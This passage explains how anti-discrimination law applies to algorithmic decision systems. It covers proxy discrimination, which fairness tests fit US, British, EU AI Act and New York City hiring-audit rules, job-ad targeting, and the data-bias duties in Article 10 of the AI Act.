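Models complicate the legal test because several inputs together can form a close proxy even when none of them does alone. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Once the school has many female graduates, having attended it reveals little about a person's sex, but attendance combined with an age above 50 might identify only men. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* notes that courts have yet to decide how complex such a combination can be and still count as a proxy.

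### Which tests the rules call for

Few of these rules specify a technical test, so the table matches each one with the tests that would provide the most relevant evidence.

| Rule | Tests that fit | Does the rule name one? |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Paired tests, with evidence of why developers chose an input | No |
| US disparate impact | Impact ratio for each job, a check of scores against job performance, and a comparison with alternative models | The 1978 federal guidelines use the four-fifths rule, but the statute names no test |
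| Direct discrimination through a proxy, Britain and EU | The most revealing values of an input, alone and combined, and their influence on the output | No |
| Indirect discrimination, Britain and EU | Comparison of groups' outcomes, and of less harmful alternatives | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Checks of the data for label bias, missing people and proxies | No |
| New York City's hiring audits | Impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together | Yes, but without a pass mark |

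For direct discrimination, the individual values in a column matter more than the column's average association with a protected trait. In the Adult data, the column that lists husbands and wives has a mutual information with sex of only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the values "husband" and "wife" would almost certainly count as inextricably linked to sex. All 23 people from Laos in the data are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but 23 people are too few to establish a link, and a court is unlikely to accept one after *Jyske Finans*.

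Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, has applied indirect discrimination to job advertising. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16* describes an event on the regulator's work with LinkedIn and explains that employers can target adverts by current employer, education or group membership. These attributes seem neutral, but targeting by them can steer women towards care and administrative jobs and men towards better-paid technical ones. A paired test of applications wouldn't detect this, because some people never see the advert. To detect it, the platform would have to compare who sees each job.

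Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not car insurance. Providers may use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. A bank checking its own clerks' records should often be able to show that synthetic data wouldn't be enough.

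The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. It also proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data in bias checks to other systems. Under either timetable, Article 10 lets the provider choose which test to use.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is much more specific. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios every year, and must publish a summary. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't require an audit for age or disability bias, and a low ratio doesn't by itself bar an employer from using the tool. An employer that has contributed its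 own data or has never used the tool may rely on an audit that pools data from several employers. Such an audit could miss failures in individual jobs, as the pooled figures for pymetrics did.
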